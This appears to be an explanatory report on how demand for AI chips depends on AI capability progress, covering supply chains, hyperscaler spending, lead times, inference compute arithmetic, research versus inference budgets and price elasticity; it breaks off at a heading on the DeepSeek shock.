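# How demand for AI chips depends on progress in AI capability, and how uncertainty about that progress shapes investment

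## What AI chips are, who buys them, and why they are ordered before demand is known

AI chips, or AI accelerators, are processors built for the arithmetic of AI models. A language model consists of billions of numbers, and a computer has to multiply and add using a large part of them to produce even one word. An accelerator does thousands of these calculations at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few. The leading accelerators are Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units, a type of chip first developed to draw images on a screen), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Cloud companies and AI developers buy them by the hundred thousand. They usually commit to buying them one to several years before they know how much customers will pay to use AI, or how far its capability (the range and difficulty of the tasks a model can complete reliably) will have advanced.

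Compute is the computing power that these chips supply. People measure it in arithmetic operations, hours of chip time, or the gigawatts of electricity that a data centre can draw. One leading chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, but a gigawatt runs somewhat fewer than a million of them because cooling also uses electricity. Since chips differ widely in performance, analysts often convert them into "H100-equivalents", after the chip Nvidia released in 2022. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from a research institute that tracks trends in AI, puts the H100's release price at $34,000, against $5,700 for Nvidia's flagship of 2016, but a dollar spent on the newer chip bought seventeen times as much computation. Since the early 2010s, performance per dollar has roughly doubled every two and a half years.

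### From the designer to the model developer

Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design AI chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures nearly all of the world's supply. Huawei is the main exception because US export controls cut it off from TSMC and pushed it into a separate manufacturing chain. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor and is the most expensive part of the package. TSMC and the memory makers depend on equipment suppliers, above all the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest features onto silicon.

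Output grows only as fast as the slowest of these suppliers. According to Epoch AI, memory suppliers were probably the slowest in late 2025. Memory was still scarce in August 2026, when Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said on the *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that memory prices had risen more than Nvidia expected and would rise further in 2027, largely because the AI build-out was using up the supply.

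Finished chips go into servers, which go into data centres. Most of these data centres belong to the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta. Epoch AI estimates that these four and Oracle together held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave and Nebius are smaller companies whose main business is renting out AI chips.

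Model developers are at the end of the supply chain, and several of the most important own hardly any chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies, while Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory use their parent companies' chips. The company that orders a chip is therefore often not the one whose models make it worth buying, and a change in what users will pay for AI has to pass through two or three contracts before it affects Nvidia or TSMC.

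Hyperscalers' share of direct purchases is falling. Nvidia's *Revenue by Market Platform* divides the company's data-centre sales between hyperscalers and a second group made up of neoclouds, industrial firms and other businesses. In the quarter to October 2025 the second group bought $16.1 billion of $51.2 billion, or 31%. Three quarters later it bought $40.3 billion of $89.0 billion, or 45%. Some of the second group's purchases still serve hyperscalers, which rent from neoclouds when their own building falls behind.

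### Training, research and inference

Developers use compute in three ways. Training compute is used to create a model. The chips process vast amounts of text and other data and adjust the model's numbers until it performs well. Research compute is used for experiments meant to lead to better models, though most of these experiments produce nothing that customers see. Inference compute is used to run the finished model whenever someone asks it a question or sets a software agent to work.

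The same chip can usually do training, research and inference, so these labels describe the job rather than the hardware. The distinction matters for demand because inference earns revenue from people who use AI today, while training and research earn nothing until a better model exists and somebody pays for it. Spending on training and research is therefore a bet on future capability.

Epoch AI concludes from reported figures in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for inference and the other half for research and training. In 2024 the share for research and training was higher, and most of it went to experiments rather than final training runs. These figures cover only one company, but Epoch AI finds that other developers also use more compute for experiments than for final training runs.

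By the same estimates, OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, 0.6 million. These estimates have wide margins of error, with a 90% interval for DeepMind of 1.0 to 2.5 million. The five together were using about 6 million H100-equivalents, while Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* counted more than 15 million sold worldwide. Well over half of all AI compute was therefore used for other purposes, such as serving other cloud customers or running the hyperscalers' own AI applications.

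### The present size of the market

In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion, 103% more than a year earlier. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of it, up 110%. For the following quarter, the company forecast revenue of $130 billion, plus or minus 3%, excluding any sales of data-centre processors to China. That quarter has an extra week, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026), so the forecast implies a 12% rise in quarterly revenue but only about a 4% rise in revenue per week.

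Nvidia expects its revenue to grow by about 75% in fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028. Kress, its chief financial officer, repeated that outlook on 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026). If revenue this fiscal year matches the forecast of about $424 billion, 75% growth would bring it to roughly $740 billion in fiscal 2028.

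Nvidia's chips made up about two-thirds of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025. Shipments of Google's TPUs in particular have since grown. Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that these had twice the combined computing power of the previous quarter's shipments.

A second measure of the market is capital expenditure, the money companies spend on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up what the four largest hyperscalers told investors they would spend in 2026 and tracks how those plans changed over the year.

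| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (an estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

The companies have not yet given spending figures for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", and Google expects its spending to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks the companies will probably spend a combined $1 trillion. In August, Nvidia cited an expectation that the top five hyperscalers would spend $1.3 trillion, up from nearly $800 billion in 2026, though Nvidia has an interest in a high figure.

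Capital expenditure is much larger than spending on chips. Amazon's total of $78.7 billion for the third quarter includes $27.6 billion for businesses other than its cloud division. Google spent about 65% of the quarter's technical budget on servers and networking equipment, and the rest on data centres. A server also costs much more than the chips inside it, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*.

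A third measure is computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Production* finds that the total capacity of the world's AI chips has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022 (90% confidence interval 2.7 to 4.1), doubling about every seven months. Epoch AI used company accounts and analysts' reports to estimate how many chips of each type the designers sold each quarter, then converted these numbers into H100-equivalents and fitted an exponential trend.

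Growth has slowed since 2023. In October 2026 Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI found that the capacity added each quarter had grown roughly sixfold in 2023 and about 2.5 times a year since then, doubling every nine months. They also saw signs of a further slowdown, but these were not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's newest chips, named Rubin, reached customers.

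The measures in dollars and in capacity are roughly consistent. If capacity added grows by a factor of 2.5 a year and each dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation as the year before, spending on chips must be growing by a factor of about 1.9 a year. For comparison, Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew by a factor of 2.1 in the year to October 2026.

### The installed base and yearly sales

The installed base is the stock of all chips in service at a given time. Sales are the flow of new chips in a year. Leaving aside the delay between buying a chip and switching it on, the two are linked by a simple identity:

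sales in a year = growth of the installed base + replacement of retired chips

When the installed base of AI chips grows very fast, nearly all sales add to it rather than replace old chips. Suppose the base multiplies by 3.3 each year and retirements are negligible, as Epoch AI assumes in its estimate. Then the base at the start of a year is 1/3.3, or 30%, of the base at the end, and the other 70% is new. If it multiplies by 2.5 each year, 60% is new. By this arithmetic, most of the world's AI compute is less than a year old.

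AI users rely on all the chips already installed, but chip makers depend on selling new ones. If people needed exactly as much compute one year as the year before, every existing chip would stay busy, but Nvidia would still have a terrible year. How much slower growth would hurt sales depends partly on how soon old chips need replacing. By Epoch AI's count, the median leading chip is no longer used to train the largest models 3.9 years after its release. It can do other work long after that, so age alone does not force its replacement.

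### Lead times

The lead time for compute is the time between committing to buy it and being able to use it. A buyer needs chips, a building to put them in and enough electricity to run them, so the lead time ends only when the last of these is ready. Chips delivered before a site has power earn no revenue until it does.

Recent contracts show how far ahead buyers commit. In August 2026 Amazon's cloud division agreed to deploy another 2 million Nvidia GPUs, with deliveries from that quarter to the middle of 2028. Meta owns a one-fifth share in data-centre projects in Texas and Louisiana that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will start paying rent on the Texas project in 2028 and the Louisiana project in 2029. OpenAI's existing and planned commitments to Nvidia hardware extend to 2030 and total about 12 gigawatts, according to Nvidia. OpenAI's entire compute fleet drew 1.9 gigawatts at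 the end of 2025.

At the end of September 2026, Google had committed to $924 billion in future purchases, as Fitzgerald records, and to another $152 billion in leases that had not yet begun and similar obligations. The purchases alone are more than four times its planned capital expenditure for 2026, although they also include energy and inventory. Chip makers have to order ahead as well. In October, Nvidia had $390 billion in commitments to its suppliers.

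Even a signed contract does not guarantee when capacity will arrive. In October, Microsoft lowered its spending plan for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

OpenAI's recent growth shows how hard it is to choose the right quantity so far ahead. Epoch AI estimates that the company's compute grew about seventeenfold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. With a two-year lead time, a planner would have had to order that increase in 2023, based on expected demand for models that did not yet exist from customers who had not yet signed up. An order that proves too large is hard to undo because the assets last for years. Google depreciates its servers over six years and its data centres over seven to forty, so a server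 that enters service in 2029 will still be depreciating in 2034.

Current sales are a poor guide to whether such orders are too large or too small, because they are limited by what the factories can make. In August Kress told analysts that customers' forecasts pointed to a doubling of Nvidia's business in the coming year, but that the company could supply growth of only about 70%. She expected supply to remain the bottleneck at least until January 2028. While supply is short, Nvidia's accounts don't distinguish chips bought to serve paying users from chips bought in the hope of a better model. Demand for the two would diverge if progress slowed. Does demand for chips depend on models continuing to improve, or could wider use of existing models keep the factories busy? And what do buyers and sellers do when nobody knows whether models will improve?

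## How a more capable model creates demand for chips

A developer needs inference compute only when somebody gives its model work to do. How many chips the work takes depends on four quantities:

chips needed = tasks per day × tokens per task × compute per token ÷ useful output per chip per day

Developers count and bill the use of a model in tokens, units of text that are each about three-quarters of an English word. Compute per token is the number of arithmetic operations the model performs to read or write one token. Useful output per chip is the number of operations a chip completes in practice. This is far below the number on its specification sheet, mostly because a chip running a language model spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. Training and research require additional chips.

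### How capability changes each quantity

The number of tasks rises when a model becomes good enough to be worth paying for. Suppose a company pays $400 for a day of an employee's work and considers giving that work to an agent, a program that uses a model to carry out a task in many steps. The agent costs $50 to run, and checking its work costs another $50. If it succeeds, the company saves the $400. If it fails, the employee does the work after all and spends another $200 worth of time clearing up. With a success rate of p, the company's average gain per attempt in dollars is:

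400p − 200(1 − p) − 100 = 600p − 300

The company breaks even when the agent succeeds half the time. At 40% it loses $60 per attempt on average, so it gives the agent none of these tasks. At 60% it gains $60 per attempt on average and can hand over all of them. The break-even point differs for other kinds of work, depending on how much a mistake costs and how easily someone can spot it. Total demand therefore rises more smoothly than demand for any one kind of task.

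Tokens per task rise because a better model can work for longer. An agent reads files, writes a plan, runs a program, reads the result and tries again, and every step uses tokens. If a model usually goes wrong after an hour, customers have little reason to pay for a day's worth of its tokens. Agents need 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as ordinary chatbots, according to the trade publication R&D World. A better model can also use fewer tokens per task, since it may succeed on the first attempt where a weaker one needed five.

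Compute per token depends mainly on the size of the model. A model performs roughly two operations per token for each parameter (stored number) that it uses. If a developer doubles the parameters in use to get a better model, each token needs twice as much compute, although developers also keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations.

The last quantity, useful output per chip, depends more on engineering than on capability. Jason Li found in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before, so the same amount of work would have taken over 40% less computing capacity.

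### A chat question and a day's work

Suppose a chat question uses 1,000 tokens on a model with 100 billion parameters in use. For comparison, suppose an agent doing a task that would take a skilled person a working day runs on a model twice as large and processes 10 million tokens, not counting text it has already read and can look up with little computation.

An H100 has a theoretical peak of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. We assume that it achieves 10% of that. Epoch AI assumes 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model generates a lot of text. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that an hour on an H100 cost Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, about $2 in 2024.

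| | Chat question | Day-long agent task |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1,000 | 10 million |
| Operations per token | 200 billion | 400 billion |
| Time on one H100 | 1 second | 5.6 hours |
| Cost of compute | $0.0006 | $11 |
| Assumed tasks per day | 1 billion | 1 million |
| H100s needed, running day and night | 12,000 | 230,000 |

A day-long agent task takes as much compute as 20,000 chat questions. If a million people each assigned one such task a day, they would need about twenty times as many chips as a billion chat questions a day would. About 7 million such people would use all the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

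The token counts are assumptions, and the chip counts change in proportion to them. If the agent needed only 1 million tokens, it would take 23,000 chips instead of 230,000, still about twice as many as the billion questions require. A real fleet would also need spare chips for busy hours. But the gap is so wide that demand for inference chips depends much more on whether people delegate long tasks than on how many people chat.

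### Evidence that use follows capability

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs models on the same tasks. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of tasks. It finds that horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold a year.

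These horizons apply to tasks with answers that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, for the same update, METR also tried models on work that calls for judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. The horizon is therefore a better guide to demand from programmers than from, say, managers or lawyers. A 50% success rate is also too low for many buyers, who would need a model to be right nine times in ten before they stopped doing the work themselves.

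Programming is also where Anthropic has found most of its customers. The company disclosed its past revenue in October 2026, when it filed to go public. *AI: Anthropic's S-1* (Parekh, 2026) gives the figures up to June, and *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) adds those for the next quarter.

| Period | Revenue | Multiple of the previous period |
|---|---|---|
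| 2023 | $41 million | |
| 2024 | $386 million | 9.4 |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | 12 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | about 2.5 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | 1.5 |

Anthropic's run-rate revenue, its latest sales scaled up to a full year, was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Parekh credits the growth to two agent products, Claude Code for programmers and Claude Cowork for office work.

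Revenue and time horizons have both grown roughly tenfold a year. That fits the idea that use follows capability, but doesn't prove it, because other things changed too. Claude Code was a better product as well as a better model, and Anthropic marketed it heavily to large companies. Falling prices for a given quality of output also brought in customers who would have bought earlier models if they had been cheaper.

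OpenAI's models were broadly similar in quality to Anthropic's, but its revenue grew more slowly. Epoch AI calculated in early 2026 that, after each company reached an annual rate of $1 billion, OpenAI's revenue grew by a factor of 3.4 a year and Anthropic's by a factor of 10. If capability alone determined revenue, the two should have grown at more similar rates. Part of the gap comes from accounting. Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as its own revenue, which came to roughly $1 billion in 2025. Until 2026, OpenAI counted only a fifth of what Microsoft's customers paid for its models.

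A developer's revenue also depends on how its models compare with those of its rivals. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) connects the slower growth with what he sees as a weak period for Anthropic's models relative to OpenAI's in the third quarter of 2026. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in that quarter. When customers switch developers, revenue moves from one to the other, but the industry as a whole may need no more chips than before.

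Revenue may have overstated lasting demand in the first half of 2026. Some companies had begun to treat heavy spending on AI as an achievement in itself, a habit known as "tokenmaxxing", and R&D World thinks this helped inflate Anthropic's sales. But Parekh's *AI: Anthropic's AI Compute Constraints throttling growth* describes how a shortage of compute held back the company's growth, so some customers could not buy as much as they wanted.

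Chip purchases have grown much more slowly than revenue. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was nearly 15 times that of a year earlier, but its compute costs were only 4 times as high. Its compute spending per dollar of revenue fell from $2.51 in early 2025 to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. Josh You finds in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At annual rates, its compute spending rose about 90-fold while its revenue rose about 1,700-fold.

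Most of this gap arose because Anthropic first built up computing capacity for research, and customer demand later grew to use it. In 2023 Anthropic was spending about ten dollars on compute for every dollar it earned, nearly all of it in the hope of better models. Customer use can't keep expanding into research capacity at the same pace for long, and the ratio of compute spending to revenue has already changed direction. In the third quarter, compute cost almost 60 cents per dollar of revenue. Anthropic mainly blamed its return to an operating loss on having bought a lot of expensive short-term capacity.

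Token counts come closer to the formula than revenue does. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the world's chips could serve and compared that with demand. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), which summarises their work, demand appeared to be growing about tenfold a year and supply only three- to fourfold. They warn that supply and demand are hard to compare directly. A token from a cheap model takes far less compute than one from the best model, and an agent that repeatedly rereads the same long file adds many tokens without doing more for its user.

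If demand rises tenfold but supply grows only fourfold, use also cannot rise tenfold for long. Developers have to raise prices, limit their customers or take chips away from research. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that use was growing faster than the cost of compute was falling, and that record capital expenditure was still too small to meet demand. The revenue and token figures both show that people use AI much more as it becomes more capable, though none of them isolates how much of the increase is due to capability.

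### Why developers buy chips to improve their models

Developers also buy chips for models that have no users yet. Epoch AI assumes that developers use a model's research compute several months before its release, so this part of chip demand comes before the capability the chips help produce.

How much a developer should spend in this way depends on what it gets in return. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, discussed the question in early 2026 with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In the interview, published by Patel as *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he described the returns as "log-linear". Performance rises by equal steps each time training compute is multiplied by the same factor:

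capability = a + b × log₁₀(training compute)

The constants a and b depend on the kind of model and test. Raising compute from $1 billion to $10 billion brings as much improvement as raising it from $10 billion to $100 billion. Amodei said this holds both for pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and for reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and gets rewards for success.

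He gave a deliberately simple example. A developer spends $100 billion a year on compute, half on research and half on inference, and the inference half brings in $150 billion of revenue. If the developer raised the research share to 70%, it would have 1.4 times as much research compute, which would bring only about 15% of the improvement from a tenfold increase. The $20 billion moved out of inference would have supported $60 billion of revenue, if customers wanted the extra capacity.

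A developer that spent nothing on research would soon lose its customers to a rival with a newer model. A developer that served no customers would have no revenue to help it raise money and buy the next year's chips. Amodei therefore expects every developer to settle between these extremes. He used 50% as a round number for the share spent on research, and said the share is neither 5% nor 95%.

Logarithmic returns alone do not explain why research should stay a large *fraction* of spending as a company grows. That also requires capability to become more valuable with each step. Suppose that every equal step in capability multiplies what customers will pay for a unit of inference by the same factor. Revenue per unit of inference then grows as research compute raised to some power g. If the developer spends a share s of its budget on research, its revenue is proportional to (1 − s) × sᵍ, which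 is highest when:

s = g ÷ (1 + g)

The best research share, s, is one half when g is 1, meaning that doubling research compute doubles what each unit of inference earns. If g is one half, the best share is a third, whatever the size of the budget. But if each step in capability added the same number of dollars, the best share would shrink as the company grew, and research would become a smaller part of chip demand. The calculation leaves out competition, which pushes research up because a developer with the second-best model may lose customers even though its model has improved.

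Gui and Dai (2026) reach a related result in *Power Couple?*, which models AI and electricity. A developer chooses a level of capability x between 0 and 1, which requires compute of x raised to the power 1 + α. The parameter α sets how steeply the compute requirement rises. If the market value of capability rises at least as steeply, the developer goes to the frontier, even when the extra electricity comes from fossil fuels. If value rises less steeply, the cost of energy limits the capability the developer chooses. Gui and Dai think the first case may describe today's leading models, because breakthroughs open up new uses. They expect value to rise less steeply once the main applications are saturated. Demand for chips would then become much more sensitive to their price.

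Actual spending is in the range that Amodei describes. Epoch AI, drawing on press reports, puts Anthropic's 2025 compute costs at $4.1 billion for research and training and $2.7 billion for inference, or about 60% and 40%. According to Anthropic's own filing, it spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) estimates that less than a third went to serving customers. Revenue in those six months was $16.3 billion, so compute for serving customers cost less than 20 cents per dollar of sales.

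OpenAI's research share, by contrast, fell to about half in 2025, while its cloud computing bill rose from $6.8 billion to $16.3 billion, according to the figures Epoch AI uses.

The split between research and inference depends on sales as well as on the developer's plans. In Amodei's account, a developer decides how much compute to buy long in advance, and customer demand then determines how much of it goes to inference. Research gets the rest, so a high research share can be a sign that sales fell short of expectations. Weak sales are unlikely to explain Anthropic's figures for early 2026, since the company was short of compute at the time. It seems to have kept most of its chips for research even though it could have sold more inference.

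It is less clear whether returns are still diminishing as steeply as the logarithm implies. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had up to October 2025, and thought that AI's own contribution to research had probably caused most of the speed-up. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw no diminishing returns strong enough to stop progress from accelerating further. This is compatible with logarithmic returns, because each extra chip can add less than the one before while better methods raise what all the chips achieve together. If AI systems do more of the research, they also need chips to run on, which makes research and inference harder to tell apart.

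### The delay between capability and revenue

The least certain step is from a capable model to paying customers. In early 2026 Amodei thought there was about an even chance that AI would amount to what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years. He was less sure when trillions of dollars in revenue would follow. He thought it could take one or two years, or possibly five, though he doubted it would take that long.

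Amodei's reason is diffusion, the spread of a technology through the economy. A programmer can start using Claude Code in minutes, but in a large company, lawyers and security staff have to approve it first, and someone has to set up accounts. The company's leaders must decide that it is worth, say, $50 million, and then explain to managers two levels down how 3,000 developers will use it. He said that large companies were adopting Claude Code much faster than they usually adopt new technology, but still many months after start-ups. Some uses face longer delays outside the customer's control. An AI system might design a drug quickly, but people still have to test it, get it approved and manufacture it.

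Patel was not convinced, because companies hire people all the time even though a new employee takes months to learn the job and may turn out badly. An AI model can read all of a company's messages in minutes, and every copy is equally good, so he argued that it should be easier to bring in than a person. Yet companies worldwide pay something like $50 trillion a year in wages and far less for AI, so he suspected that the models still lack something, such as the ability to learn on the job over several months. He also cited a study in which experienced programmers believed that AI had made them faster when they had become about 20% less productive. Amodei answered that the gains inside Anthropic were unmistakable, and he estimated the total speed-up at 15–20%.

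How long demand for chips would keep growing without better models depends on which of them is right. If Amodei is, use would grow for years, because much of the demand for today's models has yet to arrive. On Patel's view, use would level off much sooner, because the missing demand will come only when developers find the missing abilities.

In programming, events since the interview favour Amodei's view. Anthropic's run-rate revenue rose from $9–10 billion at the start of 2026 to $81 billion ten months later. But the models also improved greatly during those months, so diffusion alone cannot explain the growth. Programming is also an unusually easy case, because the customers are technically skilled, the work is already on a computer and tests reveal many mistakes. Hospitals and insurers have each of these advantages to a lesser degree.

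Some products may gain little from better models, even in the long run. Amodei remarked that making a chatbot smarter "doesn't really help the average consumer that much" any more. Existing models already answer most people's questions well. He saw this as a limit of the chatbot, not of AI, because the same improvement can be worth a great deal elsewhere. Telling someone to restart a computer may be worth a few cents, he said, while suggesting to a drug company how to rearrange a molecule could be worth tens of millions of dollars, though both take only a handful of tokens. A developer that earns most of its money from fixed-price monthly consumer subscriptions may therefore see little extra revenue from a better model, even if it has to pay for more compute per answer.

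Revenue can also fall quickly. Anthropic told investors that its revenue is mainly "consumption-based" and that long-term contracts cover little of it (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*). Its customers can cut their use from one month to the next, but the company has committed to paying for compute for years.

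## Whether cheaper and more efficient AI lowers or raises demand for chips

Better algorithms let a model do a task with fewer arithmetic operations, and better chips perform more operations per dollar. Either way, a given amount of AI work takes fewer chips. But the work also becomes cheaper, so customers want more of it. Chip makers gain only if the extra work needs more compute than the improvement saves.

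In the 1860s, the English economist William Stanley Jevons saw coal use rise as steam engines became more efficient. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (Hull and Sattath, 2026) describes how the engines came to need less coal for each job while Britain burned more coal in total, because cheaper steam power let factories and transport expand. Economists call this the rebound effect, or the Jevons paradox.

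### When total demand rises

Let c be the compute needed for one unit of AI work, such as fixing one fault in a program. Suppose that sellers compete hard enough to keep the price proportional to c. The price elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If ε is the same at every price, then:

use = A × c^(−ε)

A stands for everything else that affects demand, including what the models can do. Total compute is use multiplied by c:

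total compute = A × c^(1−ε)

When c falls, total compute rises if ε is above 1 and falls if ε is below 1. If c halves, the results are:

| Elasticity ε | Use | Total compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as much | down 29% |
| 1 | twice as much | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 2.83 times as much | up 41% |

The same formula applies to better chips if c is the amount spent on chips per unit of work. The number of operations rises if customers respond at all to the lower cost, but spending on chips still rises only if ε is above 1.

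The price does not always follow c. It is close to c for open models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) found that companies hosting two of Meta's open models charged less than twice what the chips cost to rent. Prices change much less often for closed models, which only the developer and its partners can offer. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to hundreds of models. Weighted by use, closed models changed price in 0.9% of weeks and open models in 10.5%.

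If a developer halves c and leaves its price unchanged, customers have no reason to use more, so the work needs half as many chips. If the price falls by only half as much as c in percentage terms, total compute rises only if ε is above 2. A developer with customers waiting for capacity is an exception, because it can use the saved chips to serve them without cutting its price.

Elasticity can also change as the price falls. One of Hull and Sattath's examples uses the demand curve Q = 1 + 3(1 − P), where today's price P and quantity Q are both 1. If c and the price both halve, use rises to 2.5 and total compute rises from 1 to 1.25. If they halve again, use rises only to 3.25 and total compute falls to 0.81. Efficiency gains can therefore raise demand for chips at first, then lower it once customers have most of what they want.

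### How fast the price of a fixed capability falls

Epoch AI measured how quickly the price of matching scores that leading models had reached on six tests fell over three years. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. For other scores, the price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, but the fastest falls were recent and may not last.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower fall in price, of 5- to 10-fold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the same research to split the fall for open models into a factor of about 1.3 a year from cheaper hardware and a factor of about 3.2 from better algorithms (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8).

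Only these two parts reduce the spending on chips needed for a fixed amount of work, together cutting it to about a quarter of its previous level each year. At that rate, spending on that kind of work would halve every year if ε were 0.5 and double if ε were 1.5. When a seller cuts its price by accepting a thinner margin, each task still takes as much compute, so any extra use adds to demand for chips.

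Tokens per task have fallen too, so the price per token alone understates the progress. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) gives an example from an Epoch AI update. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens to get 27% on a set of university-level maths problems. In December GPT-5.2, on a low-effort setting, got the same score with 5 million.

List prices have fallen more slowly than the price of a fixed capability, because each new cheap model is also better than the last. Du (2026) estimates in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that prices halve every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class. In July 2026 the best available model was getting more expensive even as old capability got cheaper. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest current model, by about 80% and that of the mid-range Terra by 20% that month,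 according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). It did not cut the price of Sol, the most powerful version. The investor Tunguz points out that Anthropic launched Fable 5 in the same month at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of its Opus 5.

### What is known about price elasticity

Nobody has a good estimate of ε for AI as a whole. The most careful attempt is by Demirer and colleagues, who drew on cases where several companies host the same open model at different prices. Using 32,539 observations, they compared how many tokens each host sold per day as its price changed. They found an elasticity of 0.55 without allowing for differences between models. The estimate rose to 1.08 when they compared only hosts of the same model. It was 1.11 when they also allowed for lasting differences between hosts and for each model's day-to-day changes.

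An elasticity of 1.11 would raise total compute by only 8% when c halves. Given the statistical error, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.5. More importantly, the method measures competition between hosts. If one host cuts its price and takes a customer from another, its sales rise but total demand for chips does not. OpenRouter's software also sends many requests to cheaper hosts automatically. The elasticity for the whole market must therefore be lower, and Demirer and colleagues conclude that a rebound is unlikely in the short run. They leave open a larger response over several years, since companies take time to decide how much to use AI.

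A large discount in 2026 seemed to suggest the opposite. OpenRouter sold Terra and Luna at half price from 27 July to 14 August. OpenAI also cut its own prices, so for most of that time Terra cost 60% less than before and Luna 90% less. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna. Taken at face value, these figures imply price elasticities of about 1.9 for Terra and 1.1 for Luna.

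But much of this use shifted from other models. Terra and Luna's share of all tokens on the platform rose 7.1 percentage points, while the share of other developers' models fell 5.3 points and that of OpenAI's other models fell 1.9. Terra and Luna had also been on sale for less than three weeks when the discount began, so their use was likely to grow anyway. In the six days after it ended, both models cost twice as much as during the discount, yet their daily use was 38% higher, so price clearly wasn't the only cause of their growth.

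Older research on cloud computing gives elasticities on both sides of 1. Hull and Sattath cite 1.2 for Amazon's cloud in 2013, but later studies give lower figures, either 0.63 to 0.94 for most kinds of rented machine or about 0.5. None of these estimates measures how much new AI work a lower price creates. Hull and Sattath know of no estimate for matrix multiplication, the arithmetic that takes up most of an AI chip's time.

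### The DeepSeek shock of January 2025

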